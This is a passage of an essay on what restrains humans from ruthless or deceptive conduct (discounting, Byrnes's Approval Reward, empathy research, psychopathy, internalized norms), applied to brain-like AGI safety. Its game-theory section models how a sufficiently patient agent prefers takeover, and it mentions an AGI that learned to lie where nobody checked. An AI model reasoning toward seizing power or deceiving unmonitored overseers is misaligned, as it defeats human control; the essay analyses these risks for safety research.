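*Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior* (Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2014) linked the answers of 6,749 boys to their criminal records between the ages of 15 and 31. About 29 percent had a conviction. Boys who said they would certainly wait were 9.3 percentage points less likely to have one than boys who said they would certainly take the money now, with intelligence and the parents' education and income held constant. The link was clearer for property crime than for violent crime. It was about a third as strong as the link between intelligence and crime, and it shrank by roughly 40 percent when the boys' schooling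 was also held constant.

This is the opposite of what the simple claim predicts. The likely reason is that this kind of crime doesn't require planning far ahead, and a thief gets the money today but the prison sentence later, so the threat of prison hardly deters a boy who discounts the future steeply.

The effect came almost entirely from the boys who were certain they wanted the money at once. Those who would only probably take it at once had no more convictions than those who were certain they would wait.

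The question was hypothetical, and a boy who doubted that he would ever get the larger sum had a good reason to take the smaller one. That distrust might lead to crime by itself. Conviction records also include only people who were caught. A man who spent his twenties preparing a fraud that nobody would detect would look law-abiding in these records, so the study provides little evidence about patient schemers.

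The review *Value preference in forensic population* found two other follow-up studies, with opposite results. One tracked the convictions of 411 males in the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development from age 18 to 56, and found that discounting predicted them. The other followed 213 men on parole, all with substance use disorders, for an average of 14 months, and found that discounting did not predict further crime. The two results may be compatible, because the parolees had all offended already, and Åkerlund and colleagues found that impatience was a much better predictor of whether a boy offended than of how often.

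### When patience favors takeover

Patience makes the baker and the miller honest because cheating brings a small gain now and a loss every week afterward. Taking power is usually the reverse, with the struggle first and the benefits later.

Suppose two parties earn 3 points a round for as long as they cooperate. One of them could instead take over. It would grab 5 points at once but spend 20 on the struggle, and then collect 4 points in every later round because it no longer has to share. With a discount factor of d, takeover is worth

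5 − 20 + 4d + 4d² + … = −15 + 4d/(1 − d)

and cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d), as before. The table adds the option of ordinary cheating, which pays 5 points once and 1 point a round after that.

| Discount factor | Cheat | Cooperate | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | −13.3 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 30 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 104 | 300 | 381 |

A very impatient agent cheats, a moderately patient one cooperates, and a very patient one takes over. Takeover yields 18 fewer points than cooperation in the first round (−15 instead of 3) and 1 more point in each later round. The discounted total of those later gains is d/(1 − d), which exceeds 18 when d is above 18/19, or about 0.947.

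The Swedish boys were near the lower end of this range. None of them had a realistic chance of taking over anything, so their records show that patience discourages petty theft, but not how it affects someone who could seize power. Leopold II looked for a colony for years before he got one, so some people do plan that far ahead when they have the means.

Most people could not expect to gain from such a takeover, however patient they were. If a failed attempt might leave the agent with nothing, the chance of success must be above 75 percent for the takeover to be worthwhile at any discount factor, because otherwise the average later payoff is no more than the 3 points from cooperating. A lieutenant's plot is much less likely to succeed. If it has ten stages and each works 80 percent of the time, the whole plot succeeds about 11 percent of the time. He may ignore it because he correctly judges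 that it would probably fail, in which case a longer planning horizon would not change his mind.

So a longer horizon supports cooperation among people who need each other, but undermines it for an agent that doesn't need them. The losses from the struggle matter as much as patience does. If they fell from 20 points to 2, takeover would yield 3 points immediately and 4 in every later round, which is better than cooperation for any agent that cares about the future at all.

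### What carries people through long plans

The lieutenant's colleagues do pursue distant goals. They study for promotion, pay into pensions and save for their children's weddings. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that such plans work because each step feels good when the person takes it. He says this feeling usually comes from Approval Reward, which makes people enjoy the thought that others would admire what they are doing.

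One of Byrnes's examples is an 18-year-old who intends to be a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. Ordinary discounting can't easily explain her choice, because she would need a daily discount factor of about 0.99987 for the reward to keep even half its value. She has also never been a doctor, so past reward cannot have taught her that chemistry classes lead to a pleasant career. Something has to make the class attractive now, and Byrnes thinks it is almost always the approval she gets or imagines. He explains saving for a car the same way. The saver gives up some treats for three months, but enjoys telling friends about the plan, or at least imagining their reaction.

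If he is right, plans that nobody would admire should be rare even among people who think far ahead, because the early steps would take effort and bring no pride. The lieutenant can picture his family at his promotion ceremony, but no one would be proud of him for his first quiet favor to a corrupt colonel.

Byrnes argues well that a long plan must appeal to the planner in the present, but less convincingly that the appeal is nearly always approval. A planner with a world model can imagine results she has never experienced, as the child did with her father upstairs. The student might enjoy biology, dread poverty or want to cure the disease that killed her brother, and the saver might like picturing himself driving. Byrnes offers everyday examples but no experiment that separates these motives.

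Earning to give means taking a better-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, an idea associated with the effective altruism movement. It provides a partial test of Byrnes's theory of approval. He reports that most people who hear of it assume the donor really wants the money and status. He adds that the practice has become more common over the past decade, probably because there is now a community that admires it. The timing fits his theory, but a community also spreads the idea, gives career advice and recommends charities, any of which would attract more donors. Giving away half of one's salary is also unpleasant enough to explain why the practice is rare, even if approval plays no part.

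Secret projects look like a harder case because they bring little praise along the way, but Approval Reward extends to imagined onlookers. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody until he was close to a proof, but he could imagine how other mathematicians would react. Kim Philby, whom Soviet intelligence recruited in 1934, rose through the British secret service while betraying it, and fled to Moscow only in 1963. He had his Soviet handlers and a cause.

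That answer is plausible for both men, but a defender of the theory can supply an imagined admirer for almost any secret plan after the event. A better test would identify a person's admirers in advance and check whether he abandons the plan when he stops respecting them. There is some evidence that other people influence patience. *Value preference in forensic population* describes an old experiment in which prisoners who saw someone else choose a larger, delayed reward became more willing to wait themselves, and the effect lasted up to a month. The prisoners might have been seeking approval or might have learned that the delayed reward really did arrive.

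People who calculate coolly and feel little guilt are the most awkward case for Byrnes's account, which suggests two different things about them. If approval motivates long plans, people who feel little of it should struggle to carry any plan through, which fits the impulsiveness that often comes with psychopathy. But if approval also keeps people from pursuing plans that others would condemn, people without it should be freer to pursue those plans, and Byrnes does say that sociopaths can be more like ruthless planners in certain ways. Both could be true of different people. Someone who gets enough immediate pleasure from money or winning could keep a long scheme going without anyone's admiration, while someone who doesn't would act on one impulse after another.

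Even if approval is only one of several motives that sustain long plans, its role means that the rarity of plots need not reflect short planning horizons. The lieutenant plans his career twenty years ahead. He probably avoids plotting to seize the presidency because the plot would most likely fail and because he would despise himself for it.

### The length of tasks that AI agents complete

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the record rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve with Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. METR had few tasks that long, so the likely range for the Opus 4.6 estimate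 was 5 to 66 hours.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, in about 20 months agents would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year.

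METR's trend is more certain than its estimates of task length. In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour estimate might mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. Everyday work is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that for 80 percent success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's own records support. Models' judgment also remains weak. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable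 Tasks* (2026).

Even when measured accurately, task length doesn't show how far ahead a model plans. METR warns that the figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task may also need little foresight. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem. The agent has to remember what it has tried, but it doesn't have to foresee later problems when it fixes the first. Conversely, a model can draft a thirty-year pension plan in a minute. Task length also doesn't measure discounting, so a model that finishes a week's work may give no weight to what happens the week after.

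The trend does fit Byrnes's expectation that developers will treat a lack of long-term goals as a defect and keep working to fix it. Better prediction would also make long plans more attractive. If each stage of the lieutenant's ten-stage plot worked 98 percent of the time instead of 80, the whole plot would succeed about 82 percent of the time. A short horizon is therefore unlikely to restrain a brain-like AGI for long.

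Developers could try to keep the AGI's planning horizon short by training it with a low discount factor, but this might not be enough. A student who wants to become a doctor acts on a desire she feels now, whatever discount factor her brain uses when it learns from reward. An AGI that had come to want some distant result could likewise find each step toward it immediately attractive.

Lengthening the horizon might look like a safety improvement for a while. In the worked example, an agent stops cheating once its discount factor passes one half and behaves perfectly until the factor reaches 0.947. Developers who made a ruthless AGI steadily more patient would see it break fewer and fewer rules until it became patient enough to prefer takeover.

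## Innate social drives

The three explanations so far could all account for restraint in someone whose felt cost (c) is zero. But most people who could safely lie about a die roll took much less than they could have, which suggests they disliked something about lying itself.

One reason may be that the brain's reward function includes terms about other people. If so, harming or disappointing someone is unpleasant in itself, like burning a finger, regardless of how the victim responds. The cashier imagines the customer finding that he is ten dollars short, and she feels bad before she has considered her manager or the police.

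Hardly anyone doubts that people have such feelings. Researchers disagree about whether people are born with mechanisms specifically for producing them, and nobody knows how well the feelings persist when a lot is at stake.

### How a brain could respond to someone else's feelings

The brainstem receives pain signals through dedicated nerves, but it has no such input for another person's disappointment. The genome also can't attach a punishment to the idea of a disappointed customer, because that idea is learned. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

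The process starts with crude inborn detectors in the brainstem, which respond to things like a face, a human voice or the way people walk. They switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". Learned predictors (the Thought Assessors described earlier) pick up which thoughts tend to accompany this signal. Those thoughts can then switch it on even when nobody else is present.

The signal then briefly turns attention away from the thinker's own body. Suppose a man looks up and sees his boss, Zoe, looking worried. For a fraction of a second, the part of his cortex that represents feelings stops following his own heartbeat and stomach and settles on whatever feeling fits his thoughts about Zoe. A predictor that learned to recognize his own displeasure now responds to hers. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive the person signal and the displeasure signal together, and the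 combination can stand for "that person is unhappy" without any information about what is worrying Zoe.

Byrnes thinks the predictor stops learning at these moments. Otherwise it would soon learn that Zoe's displeasure doesn't predict displeasure for him, and it would stop responding to hers.

The man's reaction then depends on where Zoe falls for him on a scale from friend to enemy. Her displeasure feels bad to him if he sees her as a friend, but he enjoys it if he sees her as an enemy. Bodily arousal, the alertness that comes with anything important, multiplies this reaction. He may feel equally warm toward his boss and his neighbor, but his boss's frown affects him more because more depends on her.

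A rough formula for the proposal is:

reward = s × a × f

Here, s is the friend–enemy setting, from −1 for a bitter enemy to +1 for a close friend, a is arousal, and f is how the other person seems to feel, negative for displeasure. Suppose the cashier feels mildly friendly toward the customer (s = 0.5), is fairly alert (a = 4) and imagines his dismay (f = −2). Her own feeling is then 0.5 × 4 × (−2) = −4, which is the displeasure of 4 from the earlier example, so she returns the bill.

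If the customer had been rude enough to lower s to −0.5, the same thought would be worth +4, and she would enjoy keeping his money. If she still felt friendly but her arousal was only 0.5, her felt cost would be 0.5, the right-hand side of the inequality would be 7.5, and she would keep the ten dollars without ill will.

The formula simplifies Byrnes's proposal, since he thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself. He hasn't worked out what determines the friend–enemy setting, but suggests that one factor may be whether good things tend to happen when the other person is around.

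### Four rewards from two questions

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's output by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | **Sympathy Reward:** pleasure when they are happy, distress when they suffer | **Approval Reward:** pleasure when they are pleased with me, distress when they are displeased |
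| Enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward:** pleasure when they suffer | **Provocation Reward:** pleasure in picking a fight with them |

Answering the second question doesn't require a separate circuit. The person signal fires strongly when someone makes eye contact with a child or says hello to her, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about her. If she is repeatedly rewarded at such moments, she learns to want people to be pleased with her in particular, as well as happy in general.

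This could also explain why some people care much more about approval than about others' welfare. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly reacts to a stranger across the street would get most of her social rewards while people were looking at her. Arousal matters too. Byrnes says his nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but didn't care about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolized him.

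Only the drives in the top row of the table restrain people. Those in the bottom row can make someone accept a loss in order to hurt an enemy, so social drives make people less ruthless but not always less dangerous.

### How a thought can be enough

Someone who sees a large spider has an inborn reaction because a brainstem circuit can detect a dark, skittering shape. If the spider crawls behind the sofa, it is still dangerous, but the circuit can no longer detect it. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes asks how a brain could keep treating the hidden spider as bad.

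If punishment came only from the detector, the thought of a spider behind the sofa would feel bad at first, because it resembles the sight of one. But no punishment would follow, so the learner would gradually stop minding hidden spiders. It would also learn that it could avoid punishment by closing its eyes.

Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this mistake by putting some of its learned predictors inside the reward function. After a predictor has learned which thoughts go with seeing a spider, thinking about one can trigger a real punishment signal. The person therefore still wants the spider out of the house when her eyes are shut.

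Suppose a woman is alone in a friend's house, watering the plants, and finds the friend's diary. She is curious, and nobody would ever know if she read it. But she imagines the look on her friend's face on finding out. This thought triggers both the person signal and a prediction that the friend would be displeased with her. She feels the punishment immediately, even though the friend is in Portugal and isn't upset. Checking that the front door is locked doesn't help, just as closing her eyes wouldn't get rid of the spider.

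The woman gets punished for the thought of reading the diary, before there is anything to detect, so imagined onlookers could keep c above zero even when the chance of discovery is zero. A behaviorist reward function, like the one that taught the AGI to lie where nobody checked, would not respond to the thought.

Byrnes doesn't claim that the effect is strong. He compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't calm a person right away, but someone who sat there every day would presumably get used to it. People might likewise stop minding a secret offense after committing it many times. The die-roll studies found no sign of this in people who reported many rolls, but an hour in a laboratory is a short time for such a change.

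A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people feel guilty even when they are sure nobody will find out, which seems to show a dislike of wrongdoing rather than a fear of disapproval. Byrnes replied that someone can be sure of this and still react instinctively as if they might be found out. That is plausible, but it makes the two explanations very hard to tell apart.

### What neuroscientists have and haven't found

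Byrnes is sure about the inborn detectors and the learned predictors, and fairly confident about the shift of attention. He calls the specific social circuits "much more new and speculative" and probably oversimplified. He still calls the paper a sketch in the subtitle of its latest version, a May 2026 preprint.

Nobody has identified the cells he proposes. He guesses that the person signal comes from one of the many small cell groups in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. He expects the friend–enemy setting to consist of two cell groups that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. Researchers could look for the person signal by finding the inborn face detector, tracing its outputs, and testing each target.

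The closest finding comes from Catherine Dulac's laboratory. Ding Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that one group of cells in the preoptic area of mice becomes active when a mouse is alone and drives it to seek company. Another group becomes active when the mouse rejoins the others, and seems to signal that its need for company has been met. Company without touch did not satisfy this need.

This is good evidence that the hypothalamus contains social drives, and it makes Byrnes's proposal more believable. But wanting company is different from caring how one's companions feel, and a lonely person can still cheat his guests. Byrnes attributes loneliness to a separate circuit.

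Byrnes cites experiments in which rats helped each other, by freeing trapped rats they felt friendly toward and by choosing the arm of a maze that benefited a partner. He grants that his circuit isn't needed to explain this, because a rat might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

It is also uncertain how well the rodent findings apply to people. *Defining Social Reward* (Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues) reviewed 384 experiments covering 42,118 people and animals. The human studies relied heavily on pictures, such as smiling faces, whereas the animal studies used real encounters. Researchers also disagree about whether social rewards are inborn. Some think infants are born preferring touch and happy faces, while others think infants learn to value people because people bring food and shelter.

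Byrnes's theory is also hard to test from behavior. When the same reader suggested experiments, such as checking whether stage fright grows with the number of faces watching, Byrnes replied that he could explain either result. The theory's fit with everyday life is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and convincing support would have to come from studying brain cells.

### What people pay to spare a stranger pain

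We can ask whether people care about strangers without knowing which cells are responsible. Molly Crockett and colleagues reported a direct test in 2014. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes a task in which one participant repeatedly chooses between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The chooser always gets the money, but the shocks go to the chooser in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others.

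People paid more to spare the stranger from shocks than to spare themselves. A ruthless consequentialist would pay to avoid his own shocks but pay nothing to spare the stranger. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015) found the effect again in two placebo groups totaling 89 people. On average, they gave up an extra 10 pence per shock when the shocks would go to someone else.

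Fear of discovery or retaliation can't easily explain this. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) describes a recent version of the task in which researchers assured participants that their choices would be completely anonymous and confidential. The 2015 study also found that citalopram, a common antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made people more reluctant to inflict shocks on themselves or others. The drug changed neither the payments nor the chance of punishment, so it probably made inflicting shocks feel worse.

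Modest sums of money could still outweigh most people's concern for strangers. In an online version with imaginary shocks, *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports that people chose less money and fewer shocks in 46 percent of trials when a stranger would suffer and 37 percent when they would suffer themselves. They therefore chose more money and more shocks for the stranger over half the time. People may be less generous in real choices, since *What we say and what we do* argues that personal gain becomes more tempting when the money is real.

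Sympathy alone can't easily explain the extra 10 pence. If people disliked the stranger's pain because they felt a weaker version of it themselves, they should have paid less to prevent it than to prevent their own. They may also have disliked being the sort of person who hurts others for money, which sounds more like Approval Reward. But they could equally have been following a rule they learned as children, so the experiments show that people dislike hurting others without showing that the dislike is innate.

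### Whether empathy needs a special drive

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that ordinary learning may make people care about each other without any inborn social circuit. A brain that stored "my pain" and "your pain" as unrelated ideas would have to learn everything about pain twice. Letting the two ideas overlap is more efficient, but then your pain also seems bad to me. If this is right, people should feel most for those who resemble them, and they do feel more for their own group and for animals closely related to humans.

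Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that a competent learner would correct the mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody who has tasted both likes one because he likes the other. Suppose a baby loves hugs and at first assigns a value of 4 to the sight of his mother hugging his sister. Seeing the hug brings him no touch and therefore no reward. With a learning rate of one quarter, the value falls to 3 after the first time and to about 0.2 after the tenth, so the spillover from his love of being hugged would disappear in early childhood.

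Millidge answers that people often become hardened to suffering they see repeatedly. He suggests that when they don't, another part of the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and send a real reward or punishment accordingly. In suggesting this, he concedes most of Byrnes's point, because such a check is a special mechanism.

A reader of *Against empathy-by-default* offered a different defense. Children depend on the people around them, so they may learn that other people's happiness benefits them, and keep the habit of caring about it. Byrnes doubts that the habit would last, since he dropped his childhood bedtime as soon as his circumstances changed. He adds that teenagers are notorious for not caring about their parents' well-being while they still depend on it.

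In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes a more careful case for learning. She separates the automatic catching of another's emotion from what a person then does about it, and she thinks people learn the automatic part by association. A baby who cries hears crying while it feels distress, so the sound comes to evoke the feeling. Babies can't see their own faces, but parents act as mirrors by imitating them. Studies she cites found that parents and infants matched each other's behavior about once a minute when face to face, and that the parent was copying the infant in 79 percent of the matches.

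Her best evidence comes from rats, which freeze when they see another rat get a shock, but only if they have felt shocks themselves. She also cites a study that tested more than 100 infants four times in their first nine weeks for imitation of 11 gestures and found none in newborns.

Heyes and Byrnes agree more than her title suggests, because his predictor also has to learn from a person's own feelings before it can recognize those feelings in others. Her account explains how someone comes to feel a stranger's distress, but not why they then want to help when they could feel better by leaving the room. Something has to keep making other people's welfare matter to them. Byrnes's objection gives a good reason to think ordinary learning wouldn't do this, and his circuit is one candidate for the mechanism that does.

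### What psychopathy shows

If social drives restrain people, then people with weak social drives, such as psychopaths, should behave more ruthlessly. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled surveys of 11,497 adults and estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5 percent. The estimate was 1.2 percent in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which relies on interviews and records and is the standard test for prisoners.

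The feelings do seem weaker. Ana Seara-Cardoso and colleagues (2016) scanned people who were imagining everyday wrongs and how guilty they would feel. In most people, the more guilt they expected to feel, the more active a brain region called the anterior insula was. This link was weaker in people with more manipulative traits. The difference was unrelated to how wrong they thought the acts were, so they apparently knew the rules as well as anyone.

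Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people videos of hands touching affectionately or painfully. The offenders' brains responded less in the areas active when they experienced such touches themselves. But the difference shrank markedly when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the videos felt. The offenders could share feelings when asked but did so less on their own, which fits a weak drive to empathize better than an inability to do so.

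Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues asked 505 people online about their psychopathic traits and what they enjoy (*Inverted Social Reward*, 2014). The table gives correlations, where 1 means two scores rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Enjoyment of | Callousness | Manipulativeness | Impulsive lifestyle | Antisocial behavior | All traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty and using others | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
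| Kindness and fairness | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Admiration | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

People with more psychopathic traits enjoyed kindness less and cruelty more. The 0.70 correlation is probably inflated, because someone who admits to manipulating people on one questionnaire is likely to admit to enjoying manipulation on the other.

The last row fits poorly with Byrnes's explanation of psychopathy. He suspects that its root is chronically low arousal, which would weaken all four social rewards while leaving hunger and other drives intact. If so, people with psychopathic traits should care less about admiration, but they enjoyed it about as much as anyone else. The small positive link between enjoying admiration and manipulativeness disappeared when Foulkes and colleagues controlled for age. In a second study of 110 people, however, the more manipulative participants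 responded comparatively faster for a Facebook "Like" than for money.

Foulkes and colleagues suggest that admirers are easier to manipulate, so admiration may be a means to other ends. Byrnes could also appeal to his explanation of why approval and sympathy don't always go together. He guesses in a footnote to his 2024 paper that people with low arousal will tend to want status more than they feel compassion, though he hadn't checked this.

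Enjoying applause is different from caring what one's victims think. A swindler can love a crowd's attention and feel nothing about the widow whose savings he stole. Approval Reward would restrain him only if he disliked her disapproval, which the questionnaire didn't measure.

It is harder to show that weak social drives cause the misconduct. Kennealy and colleagues (2010) combined 32 results covering 10,555 people to see which part of the Psychopathy Checklist predicts violence. The part about impulsiveness and antisocial conduct predicted it moderately (an effect size of 0.40), while the part about callousness and manipulation added little (0.11). The comparison is somewhat unfair because the first part counts past offenses, so it partly uses crime to predict crime. But it suggests that much of the violence we associate with psychopaths comes from poor self-control.

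However, whether people cheat when cheating is safe and profitable is a better measure of ruthlessness than violence. Nobuhito Abe and colleagues (2018) gave 67 prisoners repeated chances to win money by lying about whether they had guessed a coin toss correctly. Prisoners with more psychopathic traits didn't lie more often. When they did lie, they showed less activity in a brain region associated with inner conflict, and this lower activity was correlated with faster answers.

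The missing-drives explanation predicts the second result but not the first. All the participants were prisoners who cheated a lot, which left little room for psychopathy to make a difference. Low arousal could also cause both the weak drives and the boredom and thrill-seeking that get people into trouble, so the two explanations may be impossible to separate in real patients. Millidge instead thinks that psychopaths learn poorly from reward and punishment in general, and that their lack of empathy is one result.

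The evidence therefore better supports a link between weak social drives and less discomfort about ruthless behavior than a link with the behavior itself. Impulsiveness probably explains much of the crime. Missing social drives better explain why a minority of people can deceive others without discomfort, including some with enough self-control to do it carefully.

### Ways around sympathy

Ordinary people can escape their social drives too. Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant to think about someone's suffering, so a person can feel better either by helping or by thinking about something else, which is usually easier. People can also decide that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter, isn't quite human or is doing fine. Each of these changes a term in the formula, and Byrnes thinks people are often motivated to find such excuses.

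Millidge notes that research on genocide typically finds a long period of dehumanization before the killing. This suggests that people feel something for strangers by default, since killers would not otherwise need to dehumanize their victims. For example, Leopold II never had to look at the villagers his soldiers maimed in the Congo, but his officers did, so they had to see the villagers as savages or enemies.

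He also describes a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Both groups at first responded to pain on either side, but their response to the other side's pain then died down. In an essay discussed in *does empathy have limits*, the psychologists Daryl Cameron, Michael Inzlicht and William Cunningham argue that such limits reflect people's choices more than anything built into empathy. Either way, a drive that people can switch off gives weak protection to anyone they find it convenient to ignore.

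Sympathy that works as intended can also do harm. Someone who only wanted others to feel good would have a reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to stop a struggling climber from finishing a climb that matters a lot to her. Byrnes thinks people do feel this impulse, but that Approval Reward usually outweighs it because they imagine how angry the friend would be. If he is right, respect for other people's wishes depends more on wanting their approval than on wanting their happiness.

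The wish for approval can also fail to restrain people, especially those with power. They can choose their company, and it is pleasant to choose people who approve. Their subordinates want to please them, so even honest ones drift toward flattery. A ruler may strongly want approval and still feel no restraint from it, because he imagines only approving reactions.

### Whether it is all status-seeking

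A more cynical theory holds that people want status and hide this from themselves. Robert Trivers, in *The Folly of Fools* (2011), and Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), argue that people deceive others better when they deceive themselves too. On this view, a man returns a lost wallet to look good but sincerely thinks he did it for the owner.

Byrnes agrees that people's self-image follows what others admire, but doubts that people have a special instinct for self-deception. He thinks that when people picture themselves, they tend to think of how they look to others, so the picture feels good if others would approve. A woman whose friends admire the outdoors will see her evening walks as her true self and her reading in bed as a weakness, but would see them the other way around if her friends were bookish. The same process could turn approval into a habit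 of following rules.

He treats the question of whether status is the real goal as minor. For example, a nurse will tell a patient good news whether she enjoys the prospect that he will think more highly of her afterward or just enjoys his being pleased with her now.

The theories explain restraint in similar ways. A man who wants to keep believing he is honest has to turn down some dishonest money, because taking it would feel bad even when he is alone. The theories differ over what happens when he can cheat and still think well of himself. The cynical theory fits the many small lies in the matrix task. It fits the anonymous shocks less well, unless people were protecting their self-image there too, in which case it is hard to say what "status" adds to the explanation.

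### Why evolution favored real concern over pretense

Byrnes thinks evolution favored real concern for others because people plan badly, especially when they are young. He accepts that a perfect planner would do better by only pretending to care. A hunter, for example, could share meat with his companions when they were watching and keep it when they weren't. Byrnes compares real concern to pain. People who can't feel pain know that injuries are dangerous, but they are often very careless about them.

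With the payoffs from the earlier calculation about passing strangers, a pretender gains by cheating only if fewer than one in nine of the people he cheats turn out to be lasting partners. A hunter who misjudged more often than that would do better if he liked his companions and never considered cheating them.

The economist Robert Frank suggested another reason in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Real feeling is hard to fake, so people choose partners who show it and leave out pretenders. This is plausible for people who live together for years, though swindlers can still succeed among strangers.

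Some evolutionary psychologists think pretenders could prosper as long as they stayed rare, because others would not be on guard against them. Psychopathy would then be a strategy rather than a defect. Byrnes doubts this because members of a small band would learn each other's characters whether or not they were on guard. He also points out that psychopathy is roughly as common as schizophrenia, which hardly anyone thinks was useful to hunter-gatherers. He prefers to see psychopathy as an unlucky extreme of personality traits that vary for other reasons.

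If Byrnes is right about planning, evolution gave people real concern for others partly to make up for poor foresight. An agent that predicted people well enough to misjudge fewer than one cheat in nine would not need real concern for that purpose, and could do better by faking it.

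## Internalized cultural norms

Concern for other people explains why the cashier returns the customer's bill, but not why a driver waits at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning. Nobody would suffer if he drove on. He waits because there is a rule, and people follow many such rules, about queues, clothes and table manners as well as honesty.

Breaking such a rule can be surprisingly unpleasant. The psychologist Stanley Milgram once told his students to ask strangers on the subway to give up their seats. Most reported that they couldn't do it, so he tried it himself. *Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025) recounts that he struggled to get the words out. When a passenger finally gave him a seat, his head sank between his knees and he felt "as if I were going to perish". He had broken no law and was unlikely to meet the passenger again, so almost the only deterrent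 was c, the felt cost of the act.

### Obeying a rule for its own sake

A person has internalized a norm when she wants to follow it for its own sake, even when no one is watching. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly contrasts this with following a rule because of an incentive. His example is a woman who loves driving fast but keeps to the 55 mph speed limit to avoid a ticket. If the limit goes up to 80, or she reaches a stretch of road she knows has no police, she speeds up.

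A driver might keep to 55 without having internalized the limit. A man who slows down only when his mother-in-law is in the car is protecting his reputation. A man who has driven the same road at 55 for twenty years may stay at that speed out of habit after the limit changes. Someone who has internalized the limit keeps to it on an empty road, feels guilty if he notices he is doing 70, and disapproves of drivers who pass him. Guilt and disapproval help distinguish an internalized norm from a habit, which produces neither.

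In the inequality for breaking a rule, fear of a ticket depends on L and concern for reputation depends mostly on F, while internalization raises c. Habit doesn't appear in the inequality, because a driver acting from habit isn't weighing anything. Knowing a rule is also different from internalizing it. Kelly gives the example of a scholar who has spent his life studying the norms of ancient Sparta and feels no urge to live by them.

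### How a rule could become a motive

Kelly, Stephen Stich, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich are among the researchers who think people inherit a psychology specialized for norms. In Chandra Sripada and Stich's 2006 model, a child is born with one mechanism for noticing the rules of the people around her and working out what those rules require. Another stores the rules and makes her want to follow them and punish anyone who breaks them. Her culture determines whether she grows up thinking it shameful to marry a cousin or go out without a hat, but she doesn't have to learn to care about rules. Chudek and Henrich think culture drove the evolution of this psychology because, once groups punished rule-breakers, people who quickly learned the local rules stayed out of trouble and left more descendants.

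In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes (2024) rejects the idea that people have inborn machinery for norms, as she does for empathy. She thinks the automatic part of following norms comes from ordinary learning, which people share with many other animals. In her view, children develop the deliberate part, which includes working out what one ought to do and commenting on what others do, through their dealings with other people, just as they learn to read. If she is right, parents and teachers have more responsibility than the inborn view suggests, because they give children the ability to grasp rules as well as the rules themselves.

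*The Role of Social Reinforcement* describes a related way that ordinary learning could spread norms. Learning from the natural results of one's actions can be slow or fatal. A child who eats a poisonous mushroom learns too late, and a farmer whose crop fails can't tell whether to blame his technique, the seed or the weather. A shout or a frown comes immediately and does little harm. The argument shows only that approval and disapproval could have passed on useful habits before people had any special adaptation for norms, provided that the person frowning usually meant well.

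Byrnes gives approval a different role. He thinks the circuit behind Approval Reward gives people a small reward when they imagine how someone they admire would see them, and that this happens to some people thousands of times a day. Suppose an apprentice carpenter admires a master who sands the undersides of drawers. The apprentice starts sanding them too, although no customer will look, and feels a little pride each time because he imagines the master nodding. Sanding them has become part of how he likes to see himself. The norms people adopt depend heavily on whom they admire. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore, or deliberately flout, those of 40-year-olds.

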